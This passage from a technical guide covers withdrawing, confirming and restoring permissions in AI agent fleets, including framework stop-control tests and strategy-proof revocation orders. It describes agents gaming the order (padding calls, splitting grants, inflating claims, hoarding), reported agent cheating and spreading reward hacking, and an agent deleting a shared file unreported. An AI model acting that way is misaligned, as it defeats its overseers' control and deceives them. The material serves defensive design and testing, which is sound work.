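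G3 must remain in place while any release might still need undoing, so a list of permissions to revoke goes out of date if an agent deploys something after the operator writes the list. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a runtime that guards against this. If a tool call completes after the runtime computes a rule change, the change does not take effect and the runtime must compute it again.

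### Why effects can outlast a credential

Withdrawing G2 before G3 helps only if deployments stop when G2 ends. But as Zhou and Zhang note, revoking a credential does not cancel a request an agent has already submitted. Only the service that received the request can cancel it.

Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent's work can continue even though every sign suggests it has stopped. The agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

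Frameworks for building agents have their own stop controls, and *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these work in six frameworks. Khan wrote small scripted workflows with no language model and logged whether an action still took effect after a cancellation or timeout, or while a person was deciding whether to approve a step.

| Framework | After cancellation | After a timeout | During an approval pause |
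|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, before the caller sees the timeout | No advance approval to test |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

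When a tool runs in a worker thread, alongside the main program, the program can report a cancellation while the tool keeps running. Khan found that in three of the Python frameworks, the same action stopped properly when the tool ran as a coroutine, a task that the main program can interrupt. An operator who sees only the reported cancellation can't tell whether the tool has stopped.

The approval failures arise when an agent starts several actions in the same step. The pause stops only the branch that asked for approval, so a person may reject an action that has already happened. Khan also ran four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks chosen to provoke this, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o and zero for a DeepSeek model that never started such actions together. These models are now old, and the two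 models tested on an independent customer-service benchmark mostly made consequential calls one at a time. The figures are therefore better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it does.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must admit every action before it takes effect. With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer. The gate works only if every tool goes through it. Moving to Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that it can resume after a crash, fixed only the repetition of completed actions. Actions could still take effect after a timeout or during an approval pause.

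### Confirm that the old authority has run out

A gate can block late actions at one service, but a fleet may work across several. Zhu and Wang define root-scoped quiescence as the point at which a withdrawn source of authority, called a root, can no longer lead to any new protected action at any registered service. They also give a procedure for establishing it.

The first step is a cut, an entry in a permanent ledger that retires the current version of the root. The issuer then stops creating, delegating, reactivating or enlarging authority under that version. The entry also sets the final list of services to check and the final list of messages in transit between them. The cut does not stop work that agents have already started.

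Each service then sets a barrier at the point where it makes its final decision to allow an action. It rejects any request under the retired version that reaches this point after the barrier is set, and issues a receipt for each relevant request it accepted earlier. A request may therefore succeed after the cut if it reaches this point before the barrier is set. Each service compares requests only with its own barrier, so the services do not need synchronised clocks.

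Messages in transit need separate accounting. When a message has left one service but not reached another, the sender can correctly report an empty outgoing queue and the receiver an empty incoming queue, even though there is still work to come. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier and require a record of exactly one outcome for each: a known task accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired. They match the identifiers one by one because a duplicate could hide a lost message in a count.

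A verifier then returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has its barrier, and the records account for all the relevant work and messages.
- **Not quiescent:** the records show something still open, such as a live task or a message with no outcome.
- **Indeterminate:** the verifier has found nothing open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. Suppose an agent queues a payment just before the operator revokes G4. If the payment service accepted it before the barrier, the money goes out, and the verdict can still be quiescent because there is a receipt. If the service can't report what happened to the payment, the verdict is indeterminate, and the operator should keep counting G4's 3 units towards the total.

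Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all gave the outcome they had specified. The most useful comparison involved an action that a worker had scheduled before the operator intervened. The action took effect in the two cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a cut but no barrier. The service rejected it in the two cases with both a cut and a barrier, and did so again after a restart and when a process tried to use an outdated copy of the ledger. Zhu and Wang also altered the recorded histories in 44 ways and recomputed the checksums so that they would not reveal the tampering. A separately written checker rejected all 44.

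These tests show that the implementation follows the design, but they used local simulations of services, and the actions were harmless records. A real service would need to support barriers and report what it had accepted. A service that can do neither can never contribute to a quiescent verdict, however long the operator waits. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of services, so hidden credentials like those in the example fleet's tool server would break it.

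### Block access first and clean up later

The operator can block new actions before this accounting is finished. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps in a system that lets many computers share remote memory. Several machines may hold copies of a capability, and some may receive a revocation late. The hardware that guards the memory therefore keeps its own list of revoked branches, called fences, and checks it on every request. It rejects any request that depends on a revoked capability, even if the machine that sent the request still treats the capability as valid.

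Removing the revoked records is a separate, later step. In the prototype, clearing a branch of 128 capabilities took 528 nanoseconds, and access was already blocked during that time. With the checks on, throughput reached 89.5 gigabits a second, about the same as without them.

These speeds come from specialised hardware and don't show how fast web services would be, but a gate in front of a repository could use the same method. A fence on G5 would also block G6 and G7 immediately, without waiting for the register to update. If the operator wants the sub-agent to keep working, they must re-root those two grants before fencing G5. A fence covers only the resource behind it, so it serves as one of Zhu and Wang's barriers and can't show whether another service is still acting on an earlier request.

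### Deal with half-finished work

Stopping an agent at the right moment for security can still leave the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a rented flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, so a security monitor ends the task. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

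An operator who revokes a grant to save budget has less reason to stop work so abruptly. How to treat a task depends on how far it has got:

| State of the work | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not submitted it | Cancel it |
| It is under way and safe to complete | Let it finish under a short lease for that operation only |
| It is partly done and the steps have a tested undo | Undo them, latest first |
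| Nobody knows whether it succeeded | Ask the service, and block any retry until it answers |
| It is partly done and a step has no undo | Hand it to a person |

If the operator suspects that someone has hijacked the agent, letting the work finish is no longer an option.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends deciding in advance whether each action can be undone fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't be undone. It also warns that undoing one agent's work is difficult if other agents have since built on it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and no work that tested undoing an agent's external actions after its authority had lapsed.

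*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mechanism. The software logs every tool call and pairs it with a call that reverses it. For example, it pairs booking a flight with cancelling it. If a later step fails, the software can undo the logged calls from last to first, so that it undoes each step before the ones that step depended on. On complex tasks, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and in the amount of text processed than methods that use a language model to plan the recovery.

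An operator would have to change two things before using the software for revocation. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model to find another tool for the job. After a revocation, the search for another tool would be a search for a way around the revocation, so the issuer has to mark the failure as permanent and the software must skip the search. The software also assumes that a tool with no known undo has no side effects. For a revoked grant, it is safer to assume the tool has side effects, and a person should check what it did.

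The right to undo something also takes up budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, treats any compensating action as a separate operation with its own authorisation. If the operator replaces G4 with a grant that allows only refunds, the new grant still allows changes outside the agent, so it still weighs 3 and the total does not fall. Bhatia and Neuman would attach the compensating action to the original capability, so that the agent has it when the task fails. For a fleet over its budget, it may be better to give the undo right to a person until the cleanup is finished. Bhatia and Neuman also hypothesise that easy recovery could tempt developers to check agents' intentions less carefully at the start.

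### Keep the total from swinging around the budget

An operator who removes just enough authority to meet the cap leaves no room for new grants. After the least-loss revocation of G6 and G8, the example fleet's total is exactly 20. Suppose the owner has allowed a diagnostic agent to receive grants even when they exceed the cap, and this agent holds a read grant for five minutes in every ten. Each time it receives the grant, the total rises to 21 and the operator revokes G7, which is now the least-loss choice. When the diagnostic grant ends, G7 fits again and the issuer restores it, only for the operator to revoke it again five minutes later.

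Kubernetes has several settings to prevent this kind of swing when a machine runs short of memory or disk space:

- A hard threshold triggers evictions immediately. A soft one triggers them only if the shortage lasts for a set grace period, such as 90 seconds.
- A minimum reclaim makes the kubelet free more than it strictly needs. If evictions start when free disk space falls to 1 GiB and the minimum reclaim is 500 MiB, the kubelet continues until about 1.5 GiB is free.
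- A transition period, five minutes by default, makes the kubelet wait before it changes the machine's reported condition, for example from "short of memory" back to normal.

Applied to the diagnostic agent, different waiting rules give these results over an hour, if revocation is instant:

| Rule | Changes to G7 | Time without G7 | Time over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke at once, restore as soon as there is room | 6 revocations, 6 restorations | 30 minutes | None |
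| Revoke at once, restore after 10 minutes of continuous room | 1 revocation | 60 minutes | None |
| Revoke only after 6 minutes over budget | None | None | 30 minutes |

The second rule interrupts the sub-agent once instead of six times, but leaves it without access for longer. The wait has to be longer than the gaps between bursts. The gaps here last five minutes, so Kubernetes' default of five minutes would be too short.

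The third rule keeps G7 but lets the fleet exceed the budget half the time. An operator who wants a grace period should therefore set the soft threshold below the budget. With a soft threshold of 18, for example, the operator could ask owners to return or narrow grants once the total has stayed above 18 for an hour, and revoke grants immediately only if the total exceeds 20.

With a minimum reclaim of 1 extra unit, the operator would have had to free 5 units and would have revoked G6, G7 and G8, for a loss of 7 instead of 5. The total would then be 19, so the diagnostic grant would fit without further revocation. The minimum reclaim helps only if the issuer also waits before restoring permissions, because otherwise the issuer would restore G7 at the first quiet moment and use up the spare unit.

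Kubernetes workload controllers also replace evicted pods automatically, and the Kubernetes documentation advises against scheduling pods that would immediately cause another shortage. An orchestrator could similarly create a new sub-agent and delegate the revoked permission to it, so the freeze on new grants should last until the total has settled.

### Restore access

When the budget has room again, the issuer should restore access with a new grant instead of reactivating the old credentials. In SADRA, a controller that restarts after a crash restores its fences before any affected capability can become active, and it never reuses an old identifier for new authority. Zhu and Wang likewise never reactivate a retired version of a root, so restoring access requires a new grant. The new grant should keep the old one's issue date, as a renewed grant does, so that newest-first revocation does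 not revoke the same agent's access each time.

The issuer also has to check each grant against the current rules. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which permissions changed while a system kept an archive of earlier agent versions. When the system relied on old checks to choose a version, 22 of 72 runs ended with an unsafe one. Checking the archived parent version against current permissions did not change that number, but checking the chosen version again at deployment reduced it to zero. This suggests that a fleet's issuer should run the check when it reissues a grant, because the repository's contents may have changed since the operator revoked G7, or the sub-agent's task may have ended.

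The owner can approve routine restorations in advance, and the issuer then carries them out once the total has stayed low for long enough. A person should approve each restoration if the operator revoked the grant because of suspicious behaviour or a forbidden combination. Neither the agent that lost the grant nor the orchestrator above it should have a say. People tire of frequent prompts, so it is better to ask for one decision about a whole set of grants than to prompt for each.

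The issuer should restore permissions in the reverse order of revocation, with safeguards before the powers they cover and parent grants before the grants derived from them. If the operator has revoked G6, G7 and G8 and 4 units become free, the issuer should restore G7 and then G6, so that the sub-agent can read the repository before it can change it, while G8 stays revoked for now. A restoration may conflict with a new revocation, particularly if several copies of the register exist. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (2023) resolves such conflicts by applying revocations before other simultaneous changes, which favors less access.

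Agents also need to be told about the revocation, and the wording can affect what they do. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how language models respond when a tool call times out. The right response was to retry with the original key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the tool's description called an additional key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description called it an "Alternative key string". Two related models chose correctly all 40 times. The study covered timeouts, not revocations, but it is a good reason to test the wording of a revocation notice on every model in the fleet. The notice should name the grant, state that retrying will not help, and tell the agent whether to stop, undo its work or wait.

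Without such a notice, agents may treat the refusal as a temporary fault and all retry at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls this a retry storm and simulates it with 100 agents and a service that accepts 15 requests a minute. If every agent retries once a second, the service receives 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times what it can handle. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, serving each agent once would take nearly seven minutes.

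The usual remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every failure, plus a random amount so that the agents don't all retry at once. By default, *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, allows three attempts, roughly doubles the wait each time and caps it at 30 seconds. That suits a network fault that clears in seconds, but a revocation may last for hours. *EffGen* also stops immediately on errors that no retry can fix, and a revocation belongs in that group. The issuer can then keep a list of waiting agents and notify them one at a time as it restores their grants, checking the total before each notice.

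## Test whether agents can game the order

The payments agent in the example fleet can keep its grant by making 16 more calls in a month. Under the least-used order with subtree counts, the operator clears the overrun of 4 by revoking G4 (payments), which has 25 uses, and G8 (reading the web), which has 30. At 41 uses, G4 comes after G2 (deployment), which has 40, so the operator revokes G8 and G2 instead, and the lost work rises from 6 to 9. The agent can make the extra calls by splitting each of 16 real payments in two, so it doesn't have to invent any.

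### What strategy-proof means

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can do better by manoeuvring than by being honest. Here, an honest agent requests a permission when an assigned task needs it, uses it only for that task, returns it afterwards and reports its importance truthfully. Let Kᵢ(a, o) be the value of the grants that agent i keeps if it behaves in way a and the other agents behave in way o. A revocation order is strategy-proof if

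Kᵢ(honest, o) ≥ Kᵢ(a, o)

for every agent i, every a and every o. No agent can then keep more authority by asking early, renewing, splitting a grant, padding its use or overstating its importance. Because an orchestrator can manoeuvre through its sub-agents, the operator should treat each line of delegation as a single agent.

A list that the fleet's owner fixes in advance passes this test because nothing the agents do can change it. But it also ignores what their behaviour could reveal about which grants they need. The other orders use some of that information, so agents can try to game them by changing how they behave.

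### What agents can gain under each order

The table shows one manoeuvre for each order, with an overrun of 4 and the protected set exempt.

| Order | Manoeuvre | Revoked if honest | Revoked after the manoeuvre | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first | The web-reading agent requests G8 before any other grant exists | G8, G7, G6 | G7, G6 | 7 → 6 |
| Oldest-first | The deployment agent renews G2 and gets a new date | G2, G4 | G4, G5, G6, G7 | 13 → 17 |
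| Least-used, whole subtrees | The payments agent makes 16 needless calls | G4, G8 | G8, G2 | 6 → 9 |
| Largest first | The orchestrator splits G5 into three grants of weight 3 | G5, G6, G7 | G2, G4 | 12 → 13 |
| Least loss | The orchestrator says G6 is worth 6 instead of 4 | G6, G8 | G4, G8 | 5 → 6 |

Under oldest-first, renewing G2 makes the operator revoke G4 first, which frees only 3 units. The operator then revokes G5, the next oldest grant, and the cascade removes 13 more units, leaving the fleet at 8. The deployment agent keeps a grant worth 8, while the orchestrator's line loses work worth 12. This manoeuvre fails if a renewed grant keeps its original date. An agent could still let the grant lapse and request it again, so the register should record when the agent's line first held the permission for its current task.

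Inherited dates don't stop agents from requesting grants early under newest-first. In the table, the web-reading agent's early request happens to reduce the fleet's loss, because revoking G7 and G6 frees exactly 4 units. If the overrun were 5, the operator would also need to revoke G5, and the loss would rise from 7 to 12. Agents also have a reason never to return a grant, since a new one would be first in line to be revoked. The issuer can refuse requests that don't belong to an assigned task, and let an agent that returns a grant early keep the grant's original date if the same task needs it again.

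The operator can prevent padding by counting the assigned tasks that used a grant, rather than the calls made with it. The tasks have to come from outside the agent's own line of delegation, or an orchestrator could invent work for its sub-agent. Counting tasks also corrects for accidental repeats. If the payment service timed out 16 times and the agent retried each time, the retries would protect G4 from revocation under a count of calls, just as deliberate padding would.

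Splitting G5 works under largest-first because its three pieces tie with the fleet's other grants of weight 3. If the operator breaks ties by revoking the oldest grant first, it revokes G2 and G4, and the orchestrator's line of delegation keeps all its grants. To prevent this, the operator can add up the weight held by each line, since the orchestrator's total is 13 before and after the split. The issuer must also decide for itself what each grant permits. Mohammadi describes a runtime that classifies each action from evidence such as the tool's identity and the form of the request. If the runtime can't identify an action, it counts it against the budget as the heaviest type that fits.

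Some responses to largest-first revocation are welcome. An orchestrator that exchanges its administer grant for a write grant also moves down the list, but it now has less authority.

Under the least-loss order, the orchestrator can keep G6 by claiming it is worth more than 5, because revoking G4 then appears to lose less. If the payments agent also inflates its claim and both claim more than 8, the operator revokes G2 and G8, which loses 9 instead of 5.

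Giving each line a fixed number of points to divide among its grants doesn't solve this. The orchestrator could move 3 of its line's 12 points from G5 to G6. G5 would be just as safe, since revoking it would still lose all 12 points, and the operator would again revoke G4 and G8. The fleet's owner should therefore set the values, as with priorities, because team managers have the same reason to exaggerate as their agents.

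### Charge for holding authority

Access controls for people have long used budgets to discourage waste. In budget-aware role-based access control, which Farzad Salim and colleagues developed in 2012 and 2013, employees pay for permissions from a budget that expires at the end of each round. More powerful roles cost more, so employees have a reason to choose weaker ones. Parkinson and colleagues explain that this incentive depends on employees fearing an audit, and that the faster employees use up their budget, the more likely they are to be audited.

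Salim and colleagues worried that employees would spend their remaining budget before a round ended because they would lose it otherwise. Similarly, if each agent in a fleet had a monthly allowance, the agents could make a rush of unnecessary requests at the end of every month, when an overrun was most likely. Salim and colleagues also found it hard to assign a cost to every task.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents change the problem. An agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, and its budget can refill continuously instead of in rounds. But an agent isn't deterred by audits and has no built-in reason to save, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

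Continuous refilling reduces the end-of-round problem but doesn't remove it. An agent with a full budget loses any refill it doesn't use, so it can hold authority that uses less than the refill rate without drawing down its budget. In their example, reading public code uses about 1.5 units a minute, and the budget refills at 5, so an idle agent could renew that access all day and still have a full budget.

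An operator with a fleet-wide cap can adapt the idea by giving each line a limited allowance of unit-days and deducting each grant's weight multiplied by the days it is held. Requesting G8 ten days early would use 10 unit-days, and returning it would stop the deductions. When a line's allowance runs out, its grants should move to the front of the revocation order, because otherwise the deductions have no effect. As with the shared budget in elastic least privilege, the allowance must apply to the whole line.

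A holding cost discourages hoarding but not padding, because needless calls don't change how long an agent holds a grant. It also penalises long tasks. The orchestrator's line uses 390 unit-days in 30 days even if all its work is necessary, so the owner has to base its allowance on the work assigned.

### Why a known strategy-proof rule does not carry over

*Dominant resource fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and Hindman, 2011) presents a rule for sharing computer clusters that has been proved strategy-proof. The rule covers users who need different mixtures of resources, such as processors and memory. It extends max-min fairness, which gives everyone an equal share and redistributes whatever some users don't want. In the talk slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, one of three users wants only 20% of a processor, so the other two get 40% each.

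With several resources, the rule compares each user's dominant share, which is the largest share they have of any one resource. Suppose a cluster has 12 processors and 24 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 2 processors and 1 GB. The rule gives each user enough for four tasks, so A has two thirds of the memory and B has two thirds of the processors.

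If A falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, the processors run out sooner and each user gets enough for three tasks. A now has 6 processors, more than it can use, but only 12 GB of memory, so it can run three tasks instead of four. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can get a larger allocation by lying about their requirements.

The proof assumes that the operator can divide resources finely, but an agent can't hold two thirds of a permission to deploy software. Revoking whole permissions can leave part of the budget unused, and someone has to decide who gets it. Suppose the owner lowers the example fleet's budget to 18 and gives 9 units each to the orchestrator's line and the rest of the fleet. The orchestrator's line keeps G5 and loses G6 and G7. The rest of the fleet holds 11 units and has to give up at least 2, so the operator revokes G4, which leaves 1 unit of its share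 unused. G7 fits in that unit, so the orchestrator's line gets it back. Small grants help a line pick up unused budget, so agents have a reason to split large ones.

If every agent counts as a separate user, an orchestrator could also game equal shares by creating sub-agents to enlarge its line's share. Only lines that begin with the owner should receive a share.

### Draw the order at random

An agent can't improve its place in a fair draw by renewing a grant or making needless calls. Suppose the operator of the example fleet revokes unprotected grants at random, skipping any that still have others derived from them. For an overrun of 4, the average loss is about 8.6, compared with 7 for newest-first and 5 for least loss. The loss can range from 5 to 13, and the fleet loses its deployment grant 43% of the time.

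If the operator draws a new random order for every overrun, no holder can tell when its grant is next. Drawing one list in advance and keeping it for, say, three months would restore most of the predictability. Holders could see their place but not change it, and a larger overrun would revoke the same grants as a smaller one, plus those next on the list. New grants would enter the list at random positions. An agent that returned a grant and requested it again would have to keep its old position, because otherwise it could repeat this until it got a better one.

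Agents could still gain by duplicating permissions. If an agent and its sub-agent hold the same write access, at least one of them can keep writing unless the operator draws both copies. The operator should therefore draw all copies of a permission held by an agent and its sub-agents together.

Even with these fixes, a random list does not reflect the value of the work. It is more useful for breaking ties within a priority tier, where the owner has already judged the grants about equally important.

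### Do AI agents behave this way?

No published experiment appears to test whether agents manipulate a revocation order. The closest evidence concerns how agents choose between permissions and how often they cheat on tasks.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the study of over-privileged tool choice that Parkinson and colleagues cited. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. The first attempt with an ordinary tool may fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of the 544 scenarios, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in less than 10%.

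Agents were more likely to choose a powerful tool after failures. In 5 scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose one immediately; in 13, it did so after trying one ordinary tool; and in 35, after trying two. Training against harmful requests did not reliably prevent this. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

These agents were trying to finish a task and had nothing to gain by keeping a permission. The scenarios used simulated tools and included no budget or revocation. The study therefore doesn't show that agents hoard permissions. But unreliable ordinary tools could inflate the use counts of powerful permissions even if no agent is trying to keep them.

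In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to a stated cost for using powerful tools, which matters for a holding cost. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The label had the largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, whose premature use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. Labels giving an irrelevant response time didn't reduce premature use for any model.

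Most of that improvement only delayed the use of powerful tools. The same model became 15.1 percentage points more likely to try every ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. With labels alone, it completed only 21.5% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool raised that share to 51.1%, compared with 39.5% for the instruction without labels. The agents had no budget to spend, so the prices were only information. An operator who introduces a holding cost should therefore combine it with a clear instruction and enforce the limit outside the model.

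Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents from 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

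Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a forbidden boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An agent that kept its own permission by making another agent lose one would be doing something similar, but the tracker's cheating score doesn't measure competition for permissions. A model with a low score might also still inflate its use count, since it might not treat extra calls as cheating.

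The word "cheating" can also suggest more intent than the evidence supports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. An operator doesn't need to determine intent, because padded counts distort the order whatever caused them.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

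These agents were cheating on tests of their work, so the rates may not apply to permissions. But if one agent keeps a permission by padding its use, and others can read about the tactic in a shared log, they may copy it. The operator should keep details of such tactics out of the agents' shared records and test the agents both individually and as a group.

### Run a replay test

An operator can find out which manoeuvres would work by replaying the fleet's own logs:

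1. **Create overruns.** Take copies of the register from different days and lower the budget in each by varying amounts, since real overruns may be rare.
2. **Run the honest case.** Apply each order to the recorded requests and uses, and note which grants it would revoke.
3. **Add a strategist.** Let one line of delegation change only what it controls, such as when it requests a grant, how often it renews or how many calls it makes. Look for the smallest change that lets it keep more. Then repeat this for every line, and for pairs of lines working together.
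4. **Compare the results.** Record the fleet's lost work, whether people can still observe and undo what the agents do, and the value of what the strategist gained.
5. **Add the remedies.** Run the same manoeuvres again with inherited dates, task counts or a holding cost, and check that the gain disappears.

For the third step, Parkinson and colleagues suggest using software to check every sequence of requests up to a set length and report the shortest one that breaks a rule. They propose this for their own budget design, but it would also suit a revocation order.

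The test needs several sizes of overrun because a manoeuvre may work only at some of them. These are the results for the payments agent's 16 extra calls:

| Overrun | Work lost if honest | Work lost with extra calls | Payments agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 7 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Padding would seem harmless to an operator who tested only an overrun of 7, and helpful to one who looked only at the fleet's loss for an overrun of 1.

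Replayed logs show what agents could gain by gaming the order, but not whether they would try. To find out, the operator has to run the fleet's actual models in a sandbox with simulated services, telling only some agents how the order works. The operator could score the runs with the method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which plants detectable shortcuts in tasks so that software can count cheating without relying on a person or another model to spot it. For example, the operator could plant a renewal option that resets a grant's date, or a harmless payment call that no task needs, and log every agent that uses either.

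The sandbox test needs many runs, because rare behaviour is easy to miss. If an agent pads its use in 1% of runs, a test of 100 independent runs has a 37% chance of missing it. About 300 runs would reduce that chance to 5%.
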